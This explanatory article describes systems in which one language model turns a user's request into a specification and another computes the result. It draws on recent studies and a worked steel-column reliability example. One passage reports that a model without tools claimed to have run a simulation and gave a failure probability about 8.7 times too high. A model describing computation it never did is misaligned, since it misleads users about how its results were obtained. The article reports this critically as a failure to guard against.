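# Orchestrator and specialist language-model pairs: splitting specification from computation

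## What an orchestrator and specialist pair is

An orchestrator and specialist pair consists of two language models that share one quantitative task. The orchestrator receives the user's request, turns it into an explicit statement of the problem (the specification) and decides what to pass to the specialist. The specialist carries out the domain calculation, either by reasoning in text or by writing code that a computer runs. For example, an engineer may want the probability that a column buckles, or a grid operator may want the highest voltage in a district. In each case, the orchestrator must settle exactly what to compute before the specialist computes it.

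Supporters of such divisions expect two benefits, both of which can be tested. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, a position paper from Princeton, that small specialist models behind a general orchestrator would be more reliable than one large model. They also expect failures to be easier to locate, because an investigator could often trace a fault to a specialist, a decision by the orchestrator, the interface between them or a checking step.

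### The working parts

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. It stores what it has learned as numerical weights. It usually picks words at random according to their probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

A prompt is the text given to a model. In *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, Weber (2026) divides a prompt into an instruction that sets the model's general behaviour, a context that describes the current circumstances, and the task itself. The context window is the most text a model can take in at once. Each model in a pair has its own context window, so the specialist has only the parts of the user's conversation that the orchestrator sends.

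A specialist may be a fine-tuned model or an ordinary one with a specialised prompt. Fine-tuning means further training on examples from one field, which changes the model's weights. Prompting changes only the input.

A model can only produce text. To act outside the conversation, it writes a tool call, which names a function and fills in its parameters. The surrounding software executes the call and may feed the result into the next prompt. Weber uses "agent" broadly, for any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. On this definition, the instruction defines the agent and the underlying model is in principle interchangeable, so a system with five agents may run on a single model.

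### One request in five steps

*Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from structural engineering, a system that estimates how likely a structural component is to fail. It has five language-model agents and one ordinary program, so it is not a true pair, but the agents fit the two roles fairly well. One agent sorts incoming messages and another extracts the problem, which is the orchestrator's work. A third chooses a method and a fourth writes the code, which is the specialist's work. The fifth words the result. The agent that chooses the method runs on Gemma 4 E4B, fine-tuned on 150 synthetic examples, and the other four run on the larger Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open-weight model.

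The request is a paragraph of plain English about a slender steel column under an axial load. It gives a probability distribution for each of four quantities: the elastic modulus E (mean 200,000 MPa), the second moment of area I (mean 8.33 × 10⁻⁶ m⁴), the length L (mean 3 m) and the load P (mean 1,000 kN, standard deviation 200 kN). The column fails when the load exceeds the critical buckling load.

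For the specification, the system rewrites the paragraph as named fields. These hold the four variables with their distributions, and an expression that is positive while the column is safe:

g = π² · E · 1000 · I / L² − P

The factor of 1000 converts megapascals to kilonewtons per square metre, so both terms are in kilonewtons. At the mean values the column can carry about 1,827 kN. The user's remark that all the variables are independent becomes an empty correlation matrix. If the user had left out a distribution, the system would have asked for it instead of assuming one. Belova and colleagues describe much the same duties in general terms. Their orchestrator asks clarifying questions, normalises terminology and converts the request into a structured task.

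The hand-off carries the specification onward as a typed object, which the software forwards only if it satisfies a fixed format.

The system then recommends the first-order reliability method, which replaces the curved boundary between safe and failed states with a flat one at the most probable failure point, and the user confirms the choice. An agent writes a short Python script that calls a solver library, so no language model calculates the results itself. An ordinary program runs the script and reads two numbers from its last lines: a failure probability P_f of 3.87 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 258, and a reliability index β of 2.663. The two are equivalent, since β = −Φ⁻¹(P_f), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

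The reply compares β with the Eurocode target of 3.8 and lists caveats, including that the flat boundary may be a poor fit and that the load may depend on the column's geometry. These help the user interpret β but do not test it. To test it, Jeon and colleagues ran a separate Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values and counts the failures, and obtained a β of 2.649 from about 150,000 draws. An engineer with a new column would have no such result to compare against. In ordinary use, the reliability of a "checked reply" therefore depends on the checks inside the system and on the user's judgement when the system pauses for confirmation.

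### Three designs that look alike

Descriptions of orchestrators and specialists cover three designs, which differ in where the number comes from.

A specialist can calculate in text, writing out the working and stating a result. In their survey of engineering systems, Jeon and colleagues list a foundation-design assistant of this kind, with a router and several models but no code execution. The text may describe work that never took place. When the team gave the column problem directly to Gemma 4 26B without any tools, it wrote "Running this simulation yields the following approximate values" before its figures. The model had no means of running a simulation, and the failure probability it gave was about 8.7 times too high. That trial involved one model and no specialist, but a specialist that works in text could make the same mistake.

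Alternatively, the specialist writes code and a deterministic solver, ordinary software that returns the same numbers for the same inputs, runs it. The column example works this way. The model can still write the wrong code or pass the wrong inputs, but software does the arithmetic and the script can be inspected afterwards. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared text answers with executed code on 436 problems in atmospheric science, using single models rather than pairs. One kind of problem asks for a particle's diameter when a correction term in the equation depends on that diameter. Text answers often stopped after one substitution or only noted that the problem needed iteration, while code could repeat the substitution until the value settled.

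Some systems pair an orchestrator with a solver instead of a second model. In *CyberNeuro* (2026), a workbench for brain imaging and clinical data, a model interprets the request and proposes a route, then deterministic tools do the computing and a validation layer checks that the expected files exist and make sense. The paper calls this design "LLM-routed but tool-deterministic". Such systems can provide evidence about how well a model specifies a task, but not about what a second model adds.

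Working systems also mix the designs. In *One Request, Multiple Experts*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) connected a general planning model to the tools that operators use to run electricity distribution networks. Simulation and optimisation programs produce the numbers, while a small fine-tuned language model handles language-heavy subtasks, such as questions about the grid code. A translator model for each tool turns plain-language subtasks into executable commands. Such a system may count as a pair for some subtasks but not for others.

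Not every system with two models is a pair in the sense meant here. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a conversational assistant in which one model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, chooses the actions and another, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, writes the reply from a fixed contract. This separates choosing actions from writing replies but doesn't specify where a calculation would be done. The "dual-LLM" security pattern divides the work differently, to isolate untrusted text.

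### From LLM+P to planner-executor agents

Language models were writing problems down for other systems to solve before the orchestrator and specialist pair existed. *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 planning problems in English, such as rearranging a stack of blocks. GPT-4 translated each one into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation for the objects, the starting state and the goal. Fast Downward, a classical search-based planner, then looked for a plan, and GPT-4 translated the plan back into English. The method assumed that a human expert had already written the rules of each domain and supplied one worked example.

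The experiments covered 20 tasks in each of seven domains. The combination found an optimal plan for 90% of the block problems, compared with 15% for GPT-4 planning alone with an example in its prompt. On tasks where robots had to carry objects between rooms, the rates were 95% and 35%. Both scored zero on a floor-painting domain. These results are for GPT-4 as of September 2023 and don't show how well current models plan.

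Most failures came from badly specified problem files, such as files that left the floor tiles disconnected, so that no plan existed. Without the worked example, the success rate was zero in all seven domains; one file written without it contained an invented predicate and omitted the fact that a block was on the table. Using a sound solver had moved the weak point into the specification. An unsolvable planning file stops the run, but a wrong mean or unit in a numerical specification often does not, and this causes a silent error, a wrong result that looks plausible and triggers no check.

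Gong (2026) traces the later development of this line of work in *Orchestrating Workflows with Declarative Deterministic—Probabilistic Composition*. MCP-Solver, from January 2025, lets a model build a problem for a constraint solver through a series of tool calls. DUPLEX, a robot planner from March 2026, brings in a heavier model, together with the solver's diagnostics, when a lighter model's attempt fails. Although DUPLEX has two models, a classical planner does the solving.

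Developers also use language models as the specialists. In planner-executor systems, one model draws up a plan and others carry out its parts. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) combines the two approaches. Its orchestrator model reads the current planning files and picks the specialised agent that should act next, while Fast Downward is still the planner.

### Where the pair sits among current architectures

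Weber's survey names the common patterns. In a router-worker system, a central agent matches the input to one of a fixed set of tasks and calls the worker responsible for it. In an orchestrator-worker system, the central agent breaks the task up and writes each worker's prompt. Anthropic's *Orchestrator workers* (2024) describes the same pattern, in which the central model also combines the results. In a planner-executor system, the workers also return feedback, and the planner revises its plan and delegates again.

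A pair is an orchestrator-worker system with a single worker. It becomes a planner-executor system if the specialist can reject a specification as unworkable and the orchestrator then rewrites it. Weber also describes the reason-and-act loop, in which one agent alternates between reasoning and tool calls until it judges the task complete. This loop is the obvious single-model baseline for a pair because it can use the same solver without a hand-off.

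A component called an orchestrator may not work as one. The component that Jeon and colleagues call the Orchestrator sorts messages into five kinds of intent and answers general questions, which in Weber's terms makes it mostly a router. Routing alone doesn't involve writing a specification. Willison, in *Building effective agents*, gives the example of sending easy tasks to a smaller model and harder ones to a larger model. In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) propose routers that choose among thousands of existing models, guided by ratings from separate "judge" models. Their router may also break a query into parts, which brings it closer to an orchestrator, but their argument rests on choosing the right model. In an orchestrator and specialist pair, much also depends on how well the orchestrator has stated the problem.

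### Reliability and auditability

A reliable system gives correct answers, gives them consistently, and makes its errors noticeable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition that leaves out correctness. It takes four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency across runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning a limit on the harm a failure does. In its tests of 15 models released over 24 months, reliability in this sense improved only slightly while accuracy rose.

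Their measure of outcome consistency shows why people who use an agent's calculations need them to be correct as well as consistent. An agent that succeeds at a task in a fraction p of repeated runs scores (2p − 1)². Success in nine runs out of ten scores 0.64, success in half of them scores 0, and failure in all of them scores a perfect 1.

Repeated runs reveal faults that a single run can miss. *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) ran Llama-3.3 70B Instruct on beam problems 500 times for each position of the load. On beams with an overhang, the model was correct less often when the load was directly on a support.

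Auditability is the property that lets an outsider reconstruct and check how an answer arose. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from auditing, which is the work of reconstruction, and from accountability, which is the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and who was responsible if it did not. A log does not guarantee auditability. In the paper's example, a record shows that an agent called a database but omits the query and the data returned, so nobody can recover what happened. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, adds a stricter demand, that an auditor should be able to account for a decision from records alone and should treat the agent's own narrative as a claim to test.

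Either property can improve without the other. A stronger model that answers in prose may be right more often and leave no better record. The reverse happened on one of Jeon and colleagues' benchmark problems, a bridge girder with correlated loads. Their system put the failure probability at 1.2 × 10⁻³, about a nineteenth of the reference value of 2.3 × 10⁻². From the stored record, an engineer could trace the error to the system's choice of the first-order method for a strongly nonlinear problem. The unaided model's direct answer was closer to the reference value, although it had no executed calculation behind it.

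Ran and colleagues found something similar across their whole benchmark. When models able to write working programs had to compute by running code instead of working in prose, their accuracy changed by at most about three percentage points. Each answer also came with a program that someone else could read and rerun.

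## Turning a request into a specification

The request about the steel column was unusually complete. The engineer fully described all four variables and wrote out the failure formula, including the factor of 1000. Many users will provide less detail. For example, someone might ask only whether a 3 m steel column can safely take about 1,000 kN, without specifying the cross-section, the scatter in every quantity or what "safely" means. The orchestrator must get this information before a solver can run.

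### From sentences to fields

The orchestrator starts by classifying the message. Jeon and colleagues distinguish five intents: a new problem, a change to an existing one, a request to explain a result, a general question, and a reply to a question from the system. The orchestrator uses this classification to determine what to do with the existing specification. Suppose the engineer follows up with "and at 4 m?". If the orchestrator treats this as a change, it alters L and keeps the other three variables, and the mean capacity drops to about 1,028 kN. If it treats the message as a new problem, the new specification contains only the length and lacks the other three variables.

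The next step is extraction, in which the orchestrator assigns each number to a variable and a role, so that "mean 1000 and standard deviation 200" fills two separate fields of the load P. Engineers often express scatter as a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, which for this load is 0.20. If the orchestrator puts 0.20 in the standard deviation field, the specification describes a load that hardly varies, and the mistake is hard to see later because every field still holds a valid number.

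Storing the origin of each value also helps. *HEPLocalAgent 1.0* (Singh and Vempati, 2026) describes a tool that turns plain-language requests into simulations of particle collisions. The tool's internal record marks whether important values came from the user, the model or a default.

Normalisation then rewrites the extracted values in standard names, units and fields. If the column's formula loses its factor of 1000, the mean capacity comes out at 1.8 kN instead of 1,827 kN, and the column fails practically every time under a load of 1,000 kN, which any engineer would notice. The conversion is subtler in collider physics, where a request for collisions at 13 TeV gives the combined energy of two beams but the simulation program takes the energy of each beam in GeV, so the correct entry is 6,500.

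Ordinary code can do much of this work more dependably than a small language model. Singh and Vempati built two versions of the simulation input from a model's first structured proposal. One used the proposal as it was. For the other, code first restored whatever it could recognise in the user's own words, such as the energy, the number of events and the physics model, and then checked the result. Over 47 cases from three locally run models, 11 of the direct versions and 43 of the corrected ones passed an external scorer. These counts ignore three bookkeeping conventions, such as the name of the output folder, on which the tool and the scorer differ. With those conventions included, the figures are 7 and 19. Since both versions started from the same response, the gain came from the code. However, the code could restore only what its parser recognised, and where a user described the physics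 conversationally, it kept the model's interpretation.

The orchestrator must also translate loose terms into ones the solver accepts. The column's load follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a long upper tail and is commonly used to model the largest value in a period, such as the heaviest load in a year. The solver library that Jeon and colleagues built also includes the mirror image, a distribution for smallest values with a long lower tail, so a user who writes only "extreme value distribution" could get either. The table below shows the results of four versions of the specification. To make the figures easy to check by hand, it holds the capacity at its mean of 1,827 kN and varies only the load. The correct failure probability is then 2.8 × 10⁻³, compared with 3.87 × 10⁻³ in the full calculation.

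| Specification | Failure probability | Reliability index β |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel load, as the user stated | 2.8 × 10⁻³ | 2.77 |
| Factor of 1000 missing | practically 1 | far below 0 |
| Mirror-image distribution for smallest values | about 10⁻⁴⁹ | 14.8 |
| Normal load | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.13 |

A failure probability of 1 or 10⁻⁴⁹ would prompt anyone to recheck the inputs, but the result for the normal load would not. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has a much thinner upper tail, and failure depends on that tail because the capacity lies 4.1 standard deviations above the mean load. The failure probability therefore falls by a factor of more than 150, to a value that would be unremarkable for a sound structure. β also rises from below the Eurocode target of 3.8 to above it, which reverses the verdict.

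The error has a smaller effect in the full calculation, where stiffness and geometry also vary. The first-order method then gives a β of about 3.50 instead of 2.66. The higher value is still below the target, but it makes the failure probability too low by a factor of about 17. The error triggers no warning in either calculation, because no field is empty, every entry has the right type and the script runs.

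### Testing the premises

Context verification means checking that the facts a calculation needs are present, consistent and applicable to the case. Presence is the easiest to check, since software can detect an empty field. Consistency requires comparing fields. If a user calls all the variables independent and then gives a correlation between load and length, one of the two statements must be wrong. Applicability requires knowledge of the subject, and it can be uncertain even for the well-specified column.

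The formula π²EI/L² holds for a column whose ends can rotate but cannot move sideways. A column fixed at its base and free at the top has a quarter of that capacity, about 457 kN, which is less than half the mean load. The engineer supplied the formula but did not describe the supports. An orchestrator can infer the supports from the formula, but it would be safer to state that assumption.

The request also leaves open the period that the load refers to. The Eurocode target of 3.8 applies to 50 years, and 1,000 kN could be the mean of the heaviest load in one year or in fifty. If it is the yearly figure and the years are independent, then the chance of at least one failure in 50 years, with the capacity again held at its mean, is

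1 − (1 − 0.0028)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.13

or roughly one in eight. A check on field types cannot reveal this problem, because the specification has no field for the period. The system's reply compared β with the target all the same.

Developers can attach such conditions to each method as a checklist (end supports, reference period, elastic behaviour), or train a separate model to look for false premises. Some false premises become apparent only when the calculation runs. Singh and Vempati's tool correctly set up a requested simulation of a Higgs boson produced with a jet, but the physics program stopped because the chosen model of particle physics has no such process at the simplest level of approximation.

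### How well models write specifications

Models write more accurate specifications when they can copy the facts from a clear source than when they have to assemble them. In *Assistants, Not Architects*, Sahu, Bothra and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro to specify what components of computer networks achieve, what they require and what they are incompatible with, then compared the output with a human expert's specifications. They report 100% accuracy for five pieces of hardware, whose properties are listed in data sheets.

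The reported failure rate across 11 software systems is 43%, and the counts show that 20 of the 45 properties the model produced were wrong. Whole specifications fared worse. Eight of the 11 contained at least one wrong property, and only two matched the expert's with no error or omission. The model also missed 22 of the expert's constraints, an average of two per system. The expert's list was also incomplete, since the model added 14 correct properties that were not on it.

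Sahu and colleagues required references for every statement, but this did not prevent the errors. When they checked the references behind wrong properties, they found poor sources or partial information. For example, the model ruled out using Linkerd, which manages traffic between services, with Docker, which packages software to run in isolation, because of an obscure conflict between two particular versions.

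The study tested descriptions of known systems, not requests from users, and used only one model. Its results therefore apply mainly to the facts that an orchestrator has to add from outside the conversation. The stiffness of steel is like a data-sheet entry, but the right distribution for a load on a particular building, and the period it covers, are closer to the scattered knowledge that the model handled badly.

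A specification can also be correct in every line and still omit part of the request. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) examined this with Claude Opus 4.8 and 500 reported faults in real software. A formal specification here states mathematically what the repaired code must do, so a verifier can prove that a program complies for every permitted input instead of trying a few. One reported fault was a histogram cut off at the edge of its plot. The reference specification requires a box that contains every point of the figure and touches an outermost point on each side.

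To test the model's ability to specify, Ma and colleagues gave it only the fault report and the code. Three auditors, themselves language models, then judged each specification on five properties:

- It excludes no input that the correct code should handle.
- A correct program can satisfy it.
- No faulty program can satisfy it.
- Its assumptions about the surrounding code are true.
- It is faithful, meaning that it covers all the behaviour that the report asks for.

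A specification passed only if a majority of the auditors accepted all five. Besides reading, the auditors could submit trial programs to the verifier to see whether a wrong one passed, and they could run the existing functions to test the assumptions. When Ma and colleagues built their own reference specifications, they also assigned an auditor to search for a concrete case where the specification and the report conflict, such as an input for which the specification permits something the report forbids.

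The auditors rejected between 39% and 54% of the model's specifications, depending on the formal language. Lack of faithfulness was the main cause, with an average failure rate of 42.5%, while 13.1% of the specifications would have ruled out a correct program. The other three properties each failed in fewer than 4% of cases. The model usually described functions correctly, but it left too many out. In the column example, a similar fault would be turning a request to check both buckling and crushing into a correct specification of buckling alone.

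The quality also varied from run to run. In one of the formal languages, Ma and colleagues repeated the exercise four times. The model passed the audit every time on 24% of the faults, never on 28%, and sometimes on the remaining 49%. An orchestrator may therefore write specifications of different quality when given the same request more than once.

Since the auditors are language models, Ma and colleagues treat their verdicts as evidence rather than proof. The verdicts do correlate with results the auditors were not given. In a setting where the model wrote both a specification and a repair, the audit rejected 92% of the specifications behind failed repairs and 51% of those behind successful ones.

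Correct specifications from Ma and colleagues raised the share of faults the model repaired from 85.0% to between 94.0% and 96.2%. When the model wrote its own specification first, it repaired between 83.8% and 85.6%. On a set of larger repairs, the model fixed 61.2% without a specification and at most 59.9% with a correct one, perhaps because the specification drew its attention to only part of the necessary change.

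The form of the specification also mattered. When the correct specification was in structured English, 97.8% of the repairs passed the software's tests, but only 80.0% survived a search for inputs that made them behave wrongly. With formal specifications, almost every repair that passed the tests also passed verification.

These results come from one model working on software, not a pair working on quantitative tasks. But an agent given a correct specification is in much the same position as a specialist given a correct hand-off, so the results suggest that a separate orchestrator will help only if it specifies the task better than the specialist would alone.

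### One request, several valid specifications

A plain-language request often has more than one correct formal version. Bowers, Caminada and colleagues (2026), in *ABDA-NL*, describe a tool for analysing arguments, such as those in a court case over who owns a baseball. A language model translates the user's statements into formal rules, and a deterministic engine works out which conclusions stand. Two runs on the same statement may produce different rules, with one reusing a proposition already in the case file and the other introducing a new one. Both can be sound readings, but rules about the existing proposition will not automatically apply to the new one.

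Some differences of this kind are harmless. For the column, an orchestrator can define safety as capacity minus load greater than zero, or as capacity divided by load greater than one. Both definitions describe the same failures, so they give the same probability. Other differences are real choices that change the result. If the user says only "steel", the orchestrator could use a modulus of about 200,000 MPa, following American practice, or 210,000 MPa, following Eurocode 3. The larger value raises the mean capacity to about 1,918 kN and, with the capacity fixed, lowers the failure probability from 2.8 × 10⁻³ to 1.6 × 10⁻³. Neither value is a mistake, so a checker that looks for mistakes will not flag either one.

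Bowers and colleagues therefore let the user decide whether to apply a proposed rule, rather than trying to force a single translation. Their software first rejects proposals that are malformed or refer to nonexistent rules, and the model gets up to three attempts. In a separate call, a model reviews the surviving proposal for mismatches with the request, but its comments do not block the proposal. The user then sees the rule both as a sentence and in formal notation before deciding.

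The software produces that sentence from the formal rule with a fixed template, so the user reads what the engine will use. But the model writes the plain-language description of any new term, and a misleading description would make the whole sentence misleading. Bowers and colleagues give no figures for how often users catch a bad translation.

The same kind of read-back would suit the column. An engineer who typed "Gumbel" and then reads "the axial load follows a normal distribution" has a fair chance of noticing the mismatch. Jeon and colleagues' system displays the stored specification in a side panel, but it pauses only for missing information and the choice of method, and the user never has to confirm the specification itself.

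### Ambiguous and contradictory requests

Singh and Vempati wrote requests that should not go ahead as they stood, because they contained unknown particles, impossible combinations of steps, missing details or contradictions. They ran these through their tool with four small models that fit on a researcher's own hardware. The tool stopped 39 of the 96 cases. In the other 57, the system dropped, reinterpreted or filled in part of the request, then showed the user the screen for approving the simulation.

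The tool stopped eight of 16 ambiguous or incomplete cases and filled in the other eight with defaults, but it stopped only one of 12 contradictory cases. Software can look for the empty field left by a missing detail, but a contradiction often leaves no empty field because the model picks one of the two statements, and the specification then looks complete. In 15 further cases, a request for simulations over a range of energies became a single run.

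The tool wrongly rejected none of the 62 valid cases, so all its errors were in accepting cases it should have rejected. Singh and Vempati deliberately chose difficult problem requests, and they warn against reading 57 out of 96 as a failure rate for ordinary use. They did not measure how many of these cases a physicist would have caught at the approval screen. In 17 cases, the change affected something scientific that the user had explicitly requested. The release they tested could not ask the user questions, and they list an explicit clarification step among their priorities for the next version.

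### Asking, assuming or refusing

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, a 2026 study of research agents, sorts responses to an underspecified query into three categories: the agent asks a clarifying question, states an assumption and proceeds, or answers with no sign of having noticed the gap. Only the third leaves the user unaware that there was a decision to make.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, measured how much asking clarifying questions helps models. They took tasks that models could already complete, deleted one or two pieces of information, and let the models question a simulated user who knew the original task. On 100 tasks that involved outside tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 47% without questions and 78% with them, where success means that at least one of three attempts worked. It had completed all the original tasks, so asking recovered much of the loss but not all.

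Asking more often did not bring a larger gain. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, yet both gained 32 percentage points. These models date from before February 2026, and newer ones may well judge better when to ask. The difference still matters because every unnecessary question takes up the user's time and, as Pu and colleagues point out, somewhat reduces their confidence in the system.

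They also changed how the prompt described the user to Sonnet 4.5. When the prompt described someone waiting to answer, the model asked 266 questions over 300 attempts, and its score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. With a busy executive as the user, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The 142 additional questions therefore added about nine points. Whether they are worth asking depends on how serious a wrong answer would be.

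Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give a formula for the value of a question:

V(a | h) = E_o[ max_y E(U(y) | h, a, o) ] − max_y E(U(y) | h)

Here h is the conversation so far, a is the question, o is the user's answer, y is what the assistant produces, and U is its usefulness to the user. The first term is the highest expected usefulness after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers. The second is the highest expected usefulness without asking. A question is worth asking if V outweighs the burden of asking it.

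Suppose the engineer had left out the distribution of the load, and the orchestrator assigned equal probability to Gumbel and normal. With the capacity fixed, the column misses the Eurocode target under a Gumbel load and meets it under a normal one. Let the loss be 100 units for approving a column that misses the target and 10 for rejecting one that meets it. If the orchestrator doesn't ask, approving has an expected loss of 50 and rejecting a loss of 5, so rejecting is better. If it asks, the engineer can decide correctly with no loss, so the question is worth 5 units. If the orchestrator had already assigned Gumbel a probability of 95%, the question would be worth only half a unit. A question about the paint colour is worth nothing at any level of certainty, because no answer would change the decision.

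In practice, an orchestrator doesn't know these probabilities and costs. Pranav M R and colleagues tried to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, to make the judgement directly. They hid some details from complete descriptions of images and rewarded the model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. In 456 sessions with 76 people, the trained model helped users match a reference image more closely, with fewer questions and in less time. A developer could hide details from complete engineering problems in the same way, but the image results don't show how well the method would transfer to calculations.

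When a calculation takes little compute, a simpler test is available. Pu and colleagues ran each shortened task several times and compared the outcomes to find out which deletions mattered. Similarly, an orchestrator could have the specialist solve the column problem with both distributions. If both results fall on the same side of the target, stating the assumption is probably enough. If they fall on different sides, as they do here with the capacity fixed, the user should choose the distribution. This method tests only the alternatives that the orchestrator has thought of, so it would not have revealed the question about the reference period unless someone had already listed it.

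In some of their trials, Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" instead of deleting it. The vague phrase often led models to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas they were more likely to notice that something was missing when the detail was deleted. A user who writes "the usual load distribution" may therefore be at greater risk than one who doesn't mention a distribution.

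Refusal is the right response when no answer from the user would make the calculation possible. Singh and Vempati's tool blocks a request to collide a 7 TeV beam with a 4 TeV beam because its format cannot represent unequal beam energies. The column system also has limits. It handles one failure condition at a time, and only if the generated script can evaluate it directly. If an engineer asks about a whole frame that needs a finite-element model, which divides the structure into small pieces for numerical analysis, the orchestrator should reject the request as out of scope. Reducing the request to one column would produce a valid specification, but it would answer a different question.

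## What the hand-off carries and what it loses

The specification of the steel column fits in a few lines, so the orchestrator can pass on all of it. Other requests depend on a long conversation, a design report or a table of measurements, and the orchestrator must choose what to include in its message. The specialist sees only that message. In information-theory terms, the hand-off is a channel, and the information lost in it limits how often the specialist can be right.

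### The data processing inequality

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, derive this limit from the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let C be the full context available to the orchestrator, M the message it writes, and Y the correct answer. The mutual information I(Y;C) measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y, on average. Its usual unit is the bit, the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely answers. If the orchestrator writes M from C alone, then

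I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M)

The message M therefore contains no more information about the answer than the context C does. The two amounts are equal only if M keeps everything in C that bears on the answer.

The same limit applies to accuracy. An ideal reader of the full context C is right at least as often as any reader of the message M. The reader of C could write the same message, apply the best possible rule for turning messages into answers, and be right just as often as a specialist using that rule. It might also find a better rule that uses information the message left out.

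For example, suppose that the answer to 20% of requests depends on a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the top of a column can move sideways. Both possibilities are equally likely, the orchestrator always omits the fact, and nothing else in the message hints at it. The specialist can be right every time on the other 80% of requests, but it can only guess on these, so its accuracy cannot exceed

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

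or 90%. A stronger specialist or a more exact solver would not raise this ceiling.

A message can also lose a fact by replacing it with a judgement. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered and another knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely and the order and delivery are independent, each agent will correctly report a 50% chance of a match, whatever it has seen. The agents therefore learn nothing by exchanging these probabilities, although exchanging the connector types would show them whether the delivery matches the order. In a test on 60 more complicated orders, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers, while forwarding the underlying facts gave 60. An orchestrator makes the same kind of mistake when it sends "the load is fairly uncertain" instead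 of a mean and a standard deviation.

For nine versions of a task with sensor readings, Chu and Shen also calculated how much information the probabilities would lose even if every agent reported perfectly. The penalty they measured with Qwen3.5-27B differed from the calculated loss by at most 0.020 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality compares ideal readers, who make full use of whatever they receive and already know how to derive the answer from the facts. Real models do neither reliably. The column's specification completely determines its failure probability, so an ideal reader would need nothing more, but Gemma 4 26B, given the whole problem and no tools, was wrong by a factor of 8.7. The inequality does not include the work of calculation, which is the main reason for having a specialist.

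It also assumes that the specialist has no source of information of its own. If the specialist looks up a design code or test results that the orchestrator never saw, its answer can draw on more information than C contains.

The third gap is that real models use long or cluttered contexts imperfectly. Tran and Kiela represent this with a degraded context C̃, the part of C that a model can effectively use. The inequality guarantees that C is at least as informative as M, but not that C̃ is. A good message may therefore give a specialist more usable information than a single model would get from reading all of C.

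A model can fail to use information in a message, just as it can in a long context. Chu and Shen sent a model a compactly coded table of 1,024 entries and asked about one of them. The table arrived complete, but the model answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. It answered all 25 when it had more room to reason, or when the sender knew which entry was needed and sent only that one.

### Equal budgets

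A system of several models often produces more text than a single model, and extra reasoning can improve answers by itself. To remove this advantage, Tran and Kiela gave each system the same limit on thinking tokens, the words and word fragments of its intermediate reasoning. They tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining several facts.

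They compared a single model with five multi-agent designs. The sequential design is the closest to a hand-off. A planner breaks up the question, workers solve the steps in order and pass messages forward, and an aggregator writes the answer. In the debate design, two models answer separately and criticise each other's answers before an aggregator decides. The table gives the average accuracy over the four models and two question sets.

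| Thinking-token budget | Single model | Sequential | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

Several agents do better than one at the smallest budget, 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela set that budget aside because it is too small for useful reasoning in any design. From 1,000 tokens up, the sequential design scores three to four percentage points below the single model. Debate nearly matches the single model at the larger budgets, but it depends less on a hand-off because both debaters see the whole question.

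Some of the sequential design's errors seem to come from information lost in the hand-off. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue, the single model correctly answered 124 questions that the sequential system missed, and the sequential system correctly answered 72 that the single model missed. In 23 of the 124, the correct answer appeared in the sequential system's reasoning but not in its final reply. The single model lost the answer in the same way in nine of the 72.

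Tran and Kiela tested how degraded context affects Qwen3-30B-A3B with a budget of 1,000 tokens. When they masked 30% of the input or replaced that share with random tokens, the single model still outperformed the sequential multi-agent system. The two were close at 50%, and the sequential system was better at 70%. Deleting text or adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics did not reverse the ranking.

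These experiments differ considerably from an orchestrator and specialist pair. The same model filled every role, no system had a calculator or a solver, and the systems did not have to use their full budgets. Still, the experiments suggest that passing messages between copies of one model has a disadvantage, which a specialist would have to make up for with better tools or better knowledge of its field.

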